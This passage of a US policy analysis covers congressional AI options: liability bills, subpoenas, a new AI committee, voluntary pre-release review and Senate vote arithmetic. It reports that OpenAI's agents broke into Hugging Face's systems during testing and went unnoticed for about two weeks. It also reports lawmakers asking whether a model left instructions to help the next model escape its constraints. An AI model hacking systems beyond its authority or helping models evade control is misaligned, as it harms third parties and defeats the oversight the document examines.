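A more serious gap is that the bill may not cover models that a company hasn't released. To prove a careless design, the victim must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed "at the time of sale or distribution", and the strict-liability rule applies at the same moment. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could argue that it had neither sold nor distributed them. The bill is a response to chatbots that harmed teenagers, and it suits products on the market much better than accidents during internal testing.

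Under the bill, a business that uses an AI system, such as the furniture shop, would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise a court would have to dismiss the shop from the case, provided that the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach abroad, the shop could have to pay everything the developer owed. A small business that downloads a free Chinese model would be taking this risk, probably without knowing it.

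The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection. It would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterward. A law-firm alert that Mondaq reprinted warns that this could be unfair to companies and raise due process concerns.

According to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee received the bill in 2025 and has not voted on it. The bill lapses in January, when Durbin retires from the Senate. Hawley can introduce it again, but he will be in the minority and will need a Democrat to push for a hearing. Blumenthal would be an obvious partner, since he sits on the committee and already works with Hawley on AI testing. No Democrat is known to have taken over the bill.

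### Hawley's bill on hacking by agents

Hawley has also written a bill aimed specifically at break-ins, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Sen. Chris Murphy of Connecticut. He announced it on 29 September 2026, and two days later *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

The bill would amend the federal hacking law so that a victim or prosecutor no longer had to find a person who intended the break-in. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language account, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable only if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The warehouse could therefore probably sue the developer but not the shop. In this account,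 liability does not depend on a sale, so the bill would fit the Hugging Face attack better than the AI LEAD Act does.

It is less clear how much carelessness would make a developer liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted to make companies liable for "reckless design". Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, and the warehouse would need internal messages or test results to prove it. The standard 葉 describes is closer to negligence. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability, which would require no proof of carelessness. Stanciuc's account also mentions reasonable limits on hacking skills, so negligence is the best guess.

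The bill's negligence standard would be reasonable for a civil suit but harsh for a crime. The bill includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said executives could go to prison. American criminal law rarely imprisons people for failing to notice something they should have known. The sponsors could keep the negligence standard for victims seeking compensation and require recklessness for prison sentences.

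### Trahan's CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

On 7 October Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, Targeted News Service reported. The draft is probably the basis of the liability bill her office promised after the election. It is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

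This proposal is by far the best for the warehouse, which would have to prove that the agent broke in and caused the loss but wouldn't need to know anything about how the developer tested the agent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the Senate in September to adopt strict liability for developers, although he also thinks existing tort law is flexible enough to handle many new cases.

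Deliberate misuse is the difficult case for Trahan. If the shop had told the agent to break in, most people would want the shop to pay first. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was still unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do. A good bill would let the warehouse collect from the developer, and the developer could then recover the money from a user who had asked for the crime. That would protect the victim if the user had no money, and it would give developers a reason to make their agents refuse such instructions.

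The SAFE AI Act, whose main purpose is government testing, also has liability rules for unintended actions against third parties. Any such rule has to address a developer's defense that a model must have been reasonably safe because it passed the government's tests. The sponsors could copy the AI LEAD Act's sensible approach, under which breaking a safety regulation would make a product defective, but complying with one would not prove that the product was safe.

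| Law or bill | Whom the warehouse could sue | What it must prove, besides its loss and the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking law today | Probably nobody | That a person intended the break-in |
| Negligence law today | The developer or the shop | A lack of reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Apparently nobody, as a corporation; its workers could sue the developer | A careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise or a defect |
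| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer | That the developer should have known the agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | No fault |

### Whether liability makes developers more careful

The case for liability is that a company that pays for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on the liability rule. Suppose an agent performs 10 million tasks a year and one in a million leads to a break-in that does $500,000 in damage, for a total of ten break-ins and $5 million a year. A new monitoring system would cost $2 million a year and prevent half of the break-ins. Under strict liability, the developer would buy the system because it would save $2.5 million in damages. Under negligence, the developer would buy it only if it expected a court to find operating without it unreasonable, and a court is unlikely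 to do so if no competitor has such a system.

Strict liability therefore gives companies more reason to invent better safeguards. It also makes them pay for accidents nobody could have prevented, which critics consider unfair. In this example, paying for every break-in would cost the developer 50 cents per task. Customers would probably bear most of that cost, which seems fairer than leaving the loss with a warehouse that never chose to use the product. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence suits can still push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security. If he is right about the courts, strict liability will have to come from a legislature.

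Liability can also discourage companies from reporting accidents honestly, because people suing over an accident can use the report. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a 2025 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an opposite approach of giving companies immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure. The RISE Act, whose text is on Congress.wiki, is a version of this. It would protect developers from suits over errors when a professional such as a doctor uses their product to serve a client, if the developers disclose its limitations and haven't been reckless. A doctor can at least read the disclosures before using the product. Immunity would be much harder to justify in the case of the warehouse, which had no such choice. Congress could get the information more directly by requiring incident reports, as the FRONTIER Act would, and punishing companies that hide accidents.

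Courts are also slow. Garcia settled almost two years after her son's death, and companies can release several new models in that time. Liability works mainly by making executives worry in advance, and they may not worry much about a judgment that would come years later, if at all.

### Small firms

Opponents say that lawsuits would hurt start-ups most, since they can't afford the lawyers or insurance that Google can. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The objection about start-ups is strong against that bill as written, because it has no size threshold and defines an AI system so broadly that ordinary software for recommending a restaurant would count. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system, which could include a single programmer.

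AI products can also harm small firms, though, and far more of these firms use AI than develop it. A large developer can currently write a contract that makes its customers pay when its model causes harm. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable terms of that kind unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a similar rule in its model bill on product liability. A shop with ten employees would probably gain more from that protection than it would lose by paying slightly more for software.

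Congress could largely avoid the problem by applying strict liability only to the biggest developers. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute would do this for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and any frontier developer involved could have to pay the full amount before recovering a share from the others. Businesses that only use or distribute the models would be exempt, as would universities. The bill is harder on companies that let anyone download their models. They would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies they no longer control. That might end the free release of the most capable American models, which some people would welcome and others would consider a serious loss for research and competition.

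### Catastrophes too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $3 billion, because it would go bankrupt before it could pay for the rest. Shareholders would therefore not want to spend $5 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would want it. Stricter liability doesn't change this, since the company already stands to lose all it owns.

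Congress could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would inspect a company's safeguards and charge more if they were poor, so the company would bear some of the cost before any disaster. But insurers set prices from past accidents, and no AI disaster on this scale has happened. In the nuclear industry, each plant carries private insurance, and all the operators contribute to a shared pool after a major accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, which would cover less than 1% of a $2 trillion disaster.

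Weil has proposed using smaller accidents instead. If a break-in showed a loss of control that could have ended in catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages to reflect that danger. The developer in the warehouse example might then owe many millions of dollars instead of $500,000, and it would have a reason to fix the underlying fault while it was still solvent. This is the most promising way to make liability work for very large risks, but it works only if small accidents come first and judges can estimate the danger they reveal. If the first accident were also the worst, nobody would be able to pay for the harm, so for risks of that size Congress would do better to rely on tests before release and the power to stop a model.

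## Hearings, subpoenas and the dispute over a new AI committee

Trump can veto any of these bills, but Democrats don't need his approval to hold hearings. From January, their committee chairs will be able to call AI executives to testify, demand internal documents from their companies and question the officials responsible for overseeing those companies. The Senate majority can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees.

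Confirmation takes a simple majority, so Democratic senators can reject anyone Trump nominates to run the Commerce Department or to sit on FERC. They can also ask for commitments in return for their votes. In 1973 a Democratic Senate confirmed Elliot Richardson as attorney general only after he promised to appoint a special prosecutor for Watergate. Senators could ask a Commerce nominee to promise that CAISI will publish its tests of new models.

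But they have this leverage only when a post is vacant, and Trump can fill many posts with acting officials for months. He can also give AI work to an official who is already in office. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Clayton said the group would assess the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The assessment is therefore due around the start of February, when Democratic chairs could ask him to explain it in public.

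### How a subpoena works and where it fails

The Supreme Court held in 1927 that Congress can compel testimony to help it write laws. A subpoena therefore needs a legislative purpose, which a committee can easily show when its members have several AI bills pending.

In August, House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI executives. Gizmodo pointed out that he could not subpoena anyone, because that power belongs to committees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, treated Johnson as the person who had to agree to the hearings, which was closer to the political reality because committee chairs rarely defy their own Speaker.

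Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, but many Senate chairs need a committee vote or the consent of the other party's senior member. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), Cruz has sought the power to act alone as chair of the Commerce Committee, as the chair of Homeland Security already can. A Democratic chair would find that power convenient but wouldn't need it, because Democrats will be able to win a party-line vote in committee.

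Suppose the House Science Committee wants OpenAI's internal messages about the July break-in. The staff would normally ask by letter, then negotiate over dates and redactions. If OpenAI refused, the chair could issue a subpoena with a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the committee could vote to hold its chief executive in contempt, and the full House could confirm the decision by a simple majority. Opponents in the Senate could probably filibuster a contempt resolution, so the House is the better place to pursue a subpoena that a company is likely to resist.

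The House would then refer the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, who works for the Justice Department. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries between one month and a year in jail. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Trump, each served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. But the Justice Department declined to prosecute Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, whom the House had also held in contempt. The statute makes it the US attorney's "duty" to take such a case to a grand jury, but administrations of both parties have treated that duty as optional.

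If the Justice Department won't act, the House can sue, but this is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. A case that took as long would outlast the new Congress. Each chamber can also have its own officers arrest a witness, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

Enforcement is therefore weakest against Trump's officials. They can invoke executive privilege, and the law that lets the Senate sue over a subpoena generally doesn't cover them. Company executives are easier to compel. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to sue the head of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that senators were investigating over sex trafficking, and within five months a judge had ordered him to hand over documents. OpenAI and Anthropic also have less to gain from refusing, because the Federal Trade Commission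 has already issued subpoenas for documents on their recent security incidents, as Lau and colleagues report. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so the next president's Justice Department could still prosecute an executive who defied Congress in 2027.

### The letters to AI companies

Democrats have so far had to rely on letters. In October, Lofgren and her colleagues wrote to five companies with questions about their security practices. The companies were not legally required to reply, and none appears to have published a response.

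The letters that Representative Casar and other House Democrats sent in August give a better idea of what a committee might demand. The lawmakers asked OpenAI 23 questions and requested answers by 24 August. Stanciuc reports that one question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. In a letter to Anthropic, released by Casar's office, they asked when the company had learned of its own incidents and whether it had found them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. They also asked what data the models had accessed, whether Anthropic was using the same models internally, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

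The last question is the most likely to need a subpoena. A company can describe an intrusion without embarrassing itself much further, but its lawyers will not volunteer that it ignored a warning, because the admission would help anyone suing it for negligence.

After the election Casar said that AI executives should testify under oath, Claims Journal reported. Lying to Congress is a crime even without an oath, so the main effect of calling executives to a hearing would be that they have to answer follow-up questions, whereas a company can spend weeks polishing a letter. Sen. Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests, according to Newsroom America. Issuing that many could backfire, because committees have small staffs and a company facing ten overlapping demands can send a million pages and leave investigators to find the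 few that matter.

On 12 November the House Science Committee Democrats sent letters telling agencies, companies and individuals connected with their oversight to preserve all records. The letters make it harder for recipients to claim later that they deleted something innocently. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in the fall about plans for a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee to investigate OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Democratic chair could take up the investigation with Hawley in January.

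### What the Nvidia hearings brought out

The best recent example of congressional oversight came while Republicans still controlled both chambers. On 3 December, Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Senators asked whether restricted chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia. Huang had resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. He told senators he did not believe she was a Chinese asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

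Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, said the affair was not the main issue. She wanted to know how Huang had boosted profits by putting national security at risk "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report that Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Sen. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say."

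A closed interview may have produced the most important disclosure. House members questioned Huang privately for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Sen. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the public hearing that Teter had described having direct access to shape export rules before the Commerce Department issued them, and had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported this in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. Kim's summary could leave out important context, and the interview transcript would be better evidence. But senators rarely extract this kind of fact in public, where each usually gets only a few minutes. A committee that wants to understand how OpenAI missed its agents' activity for nearly two weeks should interview the engineers privately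 for a day before it questions Altman at a televised hearing.

The hearing also tested whether Congress could make a Cabinet secretary appear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had agreed to testify and then rescheduled. Sen. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed authorizing a subpoena in case Lutnick missed his new date of 17 December, and the committee agreed by voice vote with no audible opposition. Its chair, Republican Tim Scott of South Carolina, can now issue the subpoena without another vote. Lotz and Pantazi report that getting the new date took repeated negotiations, subpoena threats and White House involvement.

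Democrats are unlikely to get this much Republican help on AI safety. Republicans already had strong views on smuggling to China, which is a national security issue, and Lotz and Pantazi call the scandal one of the few issues on which the party has broadly defied Trump. Tillis is also retiring, so he has little to fear from the president.

The hearings have not shown that Nvidia broke the law, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. But some changes came without a new law. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony, lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. An AI company that expects a hearing might tighten its security so that its chief executive can announce improvements there.

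The investigation will continue under Democrats. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, the party's choice for Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The inquiry could take up much of the attention Casar wants for the companies that build AI models.

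### Who will run the committees

When a party wins control, its senior member on a committee customarily becomes the chair. Democrats had not settled every post by early December, so these are the likely chairs.

| Committee | Likely chair | What it covers in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | CAISI and the Federal Trade Commission |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Chip export controls |
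| Senate Intelligence | Mark Warner | Foreign threats and the NSA |
| Senate Energy | Martin Heinrich | FERC and the national laboratories |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Electricity, consumer protection and the FRONTIER Act |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | AI research and technical standards |
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | The conduct of federal agencies |
| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | Liability and criminal law |

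Durbin's retirement leaves the Senate Judiciary Committee, which handles the AI LEAD Act, without an obvious chair. House Democrats elect their committee chairs, and seniority doesn't guarantee the job. Garcia, for example, was in his second term when he became the ranking Democrat on Oversight in 2025.

Some senators want a new committee because a single bill to test models, punish companies and protect power customers could need the cooperation of four or five committee chairs, each with different priorities.

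### The proposals for a new committee

Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the Senate's leaders in September asking for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the new Congress (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made the same request that month, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

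Sen. John Hickenlooper of Colorado revived the idea after the election, in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November. He thought a select committee with its own power and resources could complement the existing committees and keep a "constant spotlight on AI". He also hoped it would make Democrats the party Americans trust on the subject, which is an odd argument because the committee would need Republicans to take it seriously. In the same letter, he asked for outside evaluation of models, clear rules for companies and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement.

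A select committee is set up by one chamber for a particular subject. It can usually hold hearings and, if the chamber agrees, issue subpoenas, but it often can't send bills to the floor. Van Hollen has proposed a joint committee instead, with members from both chambers. An advantage is that executives would face a single investigation instead of two. Congress used this arrangement for nuclear power from 1946 to 1977, with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. That committee was unusually powerful because it could write bills as well as hold hearings, but critics came to see it as too close to the industry it oversaw.

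Wyden and Cruz have both expressed doubts about a new committee. Senior members have an interest in protecting their own committees' jurisdiction, but the doubts have some merit. Commerce and Intelligence already have staff who know the subject, and a new committee would have to hire its own. The objection that a new committee would cause delay is weaker, because the House select committee on China held its first hearing seven weeks after the House created it on 10 January 2023.

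That committee is also the best precedent for Hickenlooper's idea. It couldn't send bills to the floor, but its leaders from both parties wrote the bill to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and Congress passed it in April 2024 as part of a foreign aid package. Other precedents are discouraging. Schumer held nine closed forums on AI with executives and researchers in 2023, and a bipartisan House task force published dozens of recommendations in December 2024. Neither effort produced a law regulating advanced models. A select committee would have powers that the forums and task force lacked, but it would need a specific bill and a standing committee willing to advance it.

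### Schumer's victory over Van Hollen

Hickenlooper addressed both men because they were competing to lead the Senate Democrats. Schumer won 38–12 in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It was the first contested race for the post in more than three decades. The count includes only 50 of the incoming majority's 56 senators, and ABC could not establish whether the other six were absent or abstained.

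Van Hollen ran as the candidate of the party's more progressive wing and argued that voters wanted new leadership. His supporters included El-Sayed and two other incoming senators, Troy Jackson of Maine and Peggy Flanagan of Minnesota. Lee (2026) reported in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Markey and Peter Welch of Vermont later said they had voted for him too. The result is weak evidence of senators' views on AI, since Van Hollen campaigned on economic populism and a senator could prefer Schumer for many reasons.

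As majority leader, Schumer will decide whether a resolution to create an AI committee gets time on the Senate floor. Republicans could filibuster it, so he would probably have to offer them equal seats or a say over subpoenas. He can avoid that negotiation by asking the existing committee chairs to hold joint hearings instead.

### When investigations lead to law

Congress questioned social media executives for years after the 2016 election but passed very little. Mark Zuckerberg testified for about ten hours over two days in 2018. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, he apologized to parents who blamed social media for harm to their children. The Senate passed a child safety bill 91–3 that July, but the House never voted on it. According to Newsroom America, Newton argues that judges and juries ended up regulating the platforms, and that Congress could fail again because nobody agrees on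 what "safe" AI means. The disagreement over social media was worse, because many Democrats thought the platforms removed too few posts while many Republicans thought they removed too many.

The Senate's investigation of Backpage did lead to a law, because senators could point to a specific practice and a specific legal protection for websites. After obtaining the company's documents, investigators reported in January 2017 that it had edited advertisements to hide signs of child sex trafficking. In April 2018 Trump signed a law removing part of that protection in such cases.

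The House investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX is an even closer precedent, because Democrats then controlled the House and Trump was president. Two crashes had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigators documented how Boeing had concealed information from regulators and how regulators had delegated too much to the company. In December 2020 Trump signed a large government funding bill that included a law tightening aircraft certification. Few people thought Boeing should certify its own planes without proper supervision, and AI companies now largely test their own models.

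The July break-in gives Democrats something comparable to investigate, but it killed nobody, so there is less pressure to act. A general hearing on the dangers of AI would probably end like the social media hearings. A subpoena for OpenAI's logs and internal messages from the two weeks before the company noticed the attack has a better chance of success, especially if Hawley supports it. If the documents showed that staff had seen warning signs, Democrats would have a strong case for mandatory incident reports and rules on containing models during tests. The documents would do much less to persuade Republicans to license every advanced model, let alone halt development.

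## What could become law while Trump is president

Democrats can pass an AI bill in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, they will normally need four Republican votes. To pass a bill over Trump's veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. None of their main AI bills is close to having that much Republican support yet. The proposals most likely to become law are therefore those that Trump has a reason to sign, or that he could stop only by vetoing a defense or spending bill.

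### What Trump wants from Congress

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on his later orders, says varying state laws create "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

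An executive order can't cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal law, and there is hardly any federal AI law for a state to conflict with. So the order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a proposal for Congress that would override most state AI laws, though not those on child safety or on how states buy and use AI. Congress has not enacted the resulting proposal, the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework also asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, which would rule out the department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill.

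The Republican-led Congress twice declined to give Trump preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on such laws from his main tax and spending bill. That December, Republican leaders gave up trying to add a similar measure to the defense bill. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass preemption without getting something in return, so preemption is the most valuable thing Democrats can offer him on AI.

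### Government review before release

The administration has moved closer to approving models than Trump's speeches suggest. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking AI companies in general for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the voluntary review would take 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version. Warner's two bills would require access 21 and 45 days before release, so the order asks for about as much time as Democrats do.

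Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the companies as "voluntold", meaning someone else volunteered them.

On 4 August, officials met the leading developers at the White House to discuss how the reviews would work, with no plan to publish the details (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). The talks produced a new voluntary framework (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). A month later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The coalition had a good case, because a small developer can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen, and Congress can't tell whether the government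 has ever asked a company to change a model.

Formally, a company can release its model whatever the reviewers think. But Hashim and colleagues thought the license in Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current practice into law, which implies that companies already wait for some kind of approval. They have reason to wait, because the government buys their products, decides where they can sell them, and has shown that it will punish a company that resists. When Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

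This practice could make a testing law more acceptable to Trump, since he could hardly call government review of new models too burdensome after ordering it himself. It could also make such a law less acceptable, because a statute with published standards would take away some of his current discretion over how strict the reviews are and whom they favor.

### The accord and the SI Force

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

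Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Besides Clayton, its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Bessent also belong to it. The force is a committee of officials with no power of its own to fine a company or stop a model.

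The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the SI Force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to.

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch for safety problems |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls |
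| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems in roughly this way in July, so the accord is at least aimed at a real problem.

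But a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The audits have no completion dates, and a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies will deal with the SI Force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This will save time, but it also lets them agree on a common position before the government hears from any of them.

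The January deadlines fall four weeks into the new Congress. If all six companies have auditors by then, Republicans will argue that a law is unnecessary. Democrats can reply that a law would take little from companies that already pay for audits, and that it would also cover Microsoft, Amazon and any signatory that later backed out. The accord probably helps the audit bills a little, because it makes it much harder for the six signatories to argue that outside audits are unworkable. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that OpenAI's Sam Altman has separately promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access".

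### What Trump has said since the election

Trump has said little about AI legislation since the election on 3 November. Claims Journal reported that three days later he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but did not explain how. On 3 December he signed the BAAJA energy law.

Others in the administration have sounded calm. In November a series of outages disrupted email, banking and air travel. Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack. Vance told Fox News, "We don't see a crisis coming down," but said the government had to be prepared for everything.

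Giella reports that before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. His first term suggests he would be more selective. He issued ten vetoes in those four years. While Democrats controlled the House in 2019 and 2020, he signed a new North American trade agreement, several pandemic relief bills and the aircraft safety law that followed the Boeing crashes. He is willing to sign a bill that Democrats helped write if he can take credit for it.

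While Congress is in session, a bill also becomes law if Trump neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. He could let a mild AI bill through this way and still tell the industry that he never supported it.

### How many Republican votes Democrats need

Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 260 representatives. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, they need the following.

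| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of about 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

If Democrats win both Louisiana run-offs, they will need only 28 Republicans to override a veto in the House. Absences can also lower the number of votes needed, because an override takes two-thirds of those voting. If 95 senators vote, for example, 64 votes would be enough. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes even when some senators are absent.

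An override is harder in the Senate, where it would need the votes of a quarter of the Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House. The election also made both targets harder to reach in one respect, because many of the Republicans who lost came from competitive seats and had the best reasons to vote with Democrats occasionally. Most of those who remain have more to fear from a primary challenger backed by Trump.

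Republicans who vote for a bill often won't vote to override a veto of it. At the end of 2025 Trump vetoed a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado, which had passed Congress without opposition. In January 2026 the House voted 248 to 177 to override him, short of the two-thirds it needed, with only about 35 Republicans in favor. With 260 Democrats, the same number of Republicans would have been enough. But it is much easier for Republicans to defy the president over a water pipeline than over new rules for an industry he strongly favors.

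Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes. They have little reason to do so under Trump, because a bill that passed with 51 votes would still need 67 to override a veto, and a future Republican majority could use the same rule. Budget reconciliation already lets a simple majority pass certain tax and spending bills without facing a filibuster. A tax on data centers might qualify, but an audit requirement would not, and Trump could veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

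### The ban, an audit bill and an electricity bill

A ban on superintelligence would not win enough Democratic votes to pass Congress. Only three of the party's 56 senators and two of its 260 representatives have publicly called for even a pause, and no Republican in Congress is known to support a ban. If the Sanders–Casar bill did reach Trump, he would almost certainly veto it, because he wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence.

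An audit bill is much more realistic. It should pass the House easily, since Trahan's FRONTIER Act is close to the middle of the Democratic Party and three Republicans sponsored the July version. Finding the four Republican senators it needs will be harder, and the clause on state laws matters more to that than the audits do. If the bill doesn't preempt state laws, Democrats might get Hawley, who wants stricter testing than Trahan does, and John Kennedy of Louisiana, who has his own bill on shutting down AI systems, but they would still need two more.

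A bill that overrode state laws could attract Republicans who want a single national standard, but it would lose some Democrats. If 12 Democratic senators refused to support it, the sponsors would need 16 Republicans to reach 60 votes. That could be easier than finding four Republicans for a bill that left state laws in place, because the Republican leadership would have a reason to help.

An audit bill would very likely die if Trump vetoed it, because an override would need the votes of 30 House Republicans and only three support the bill.

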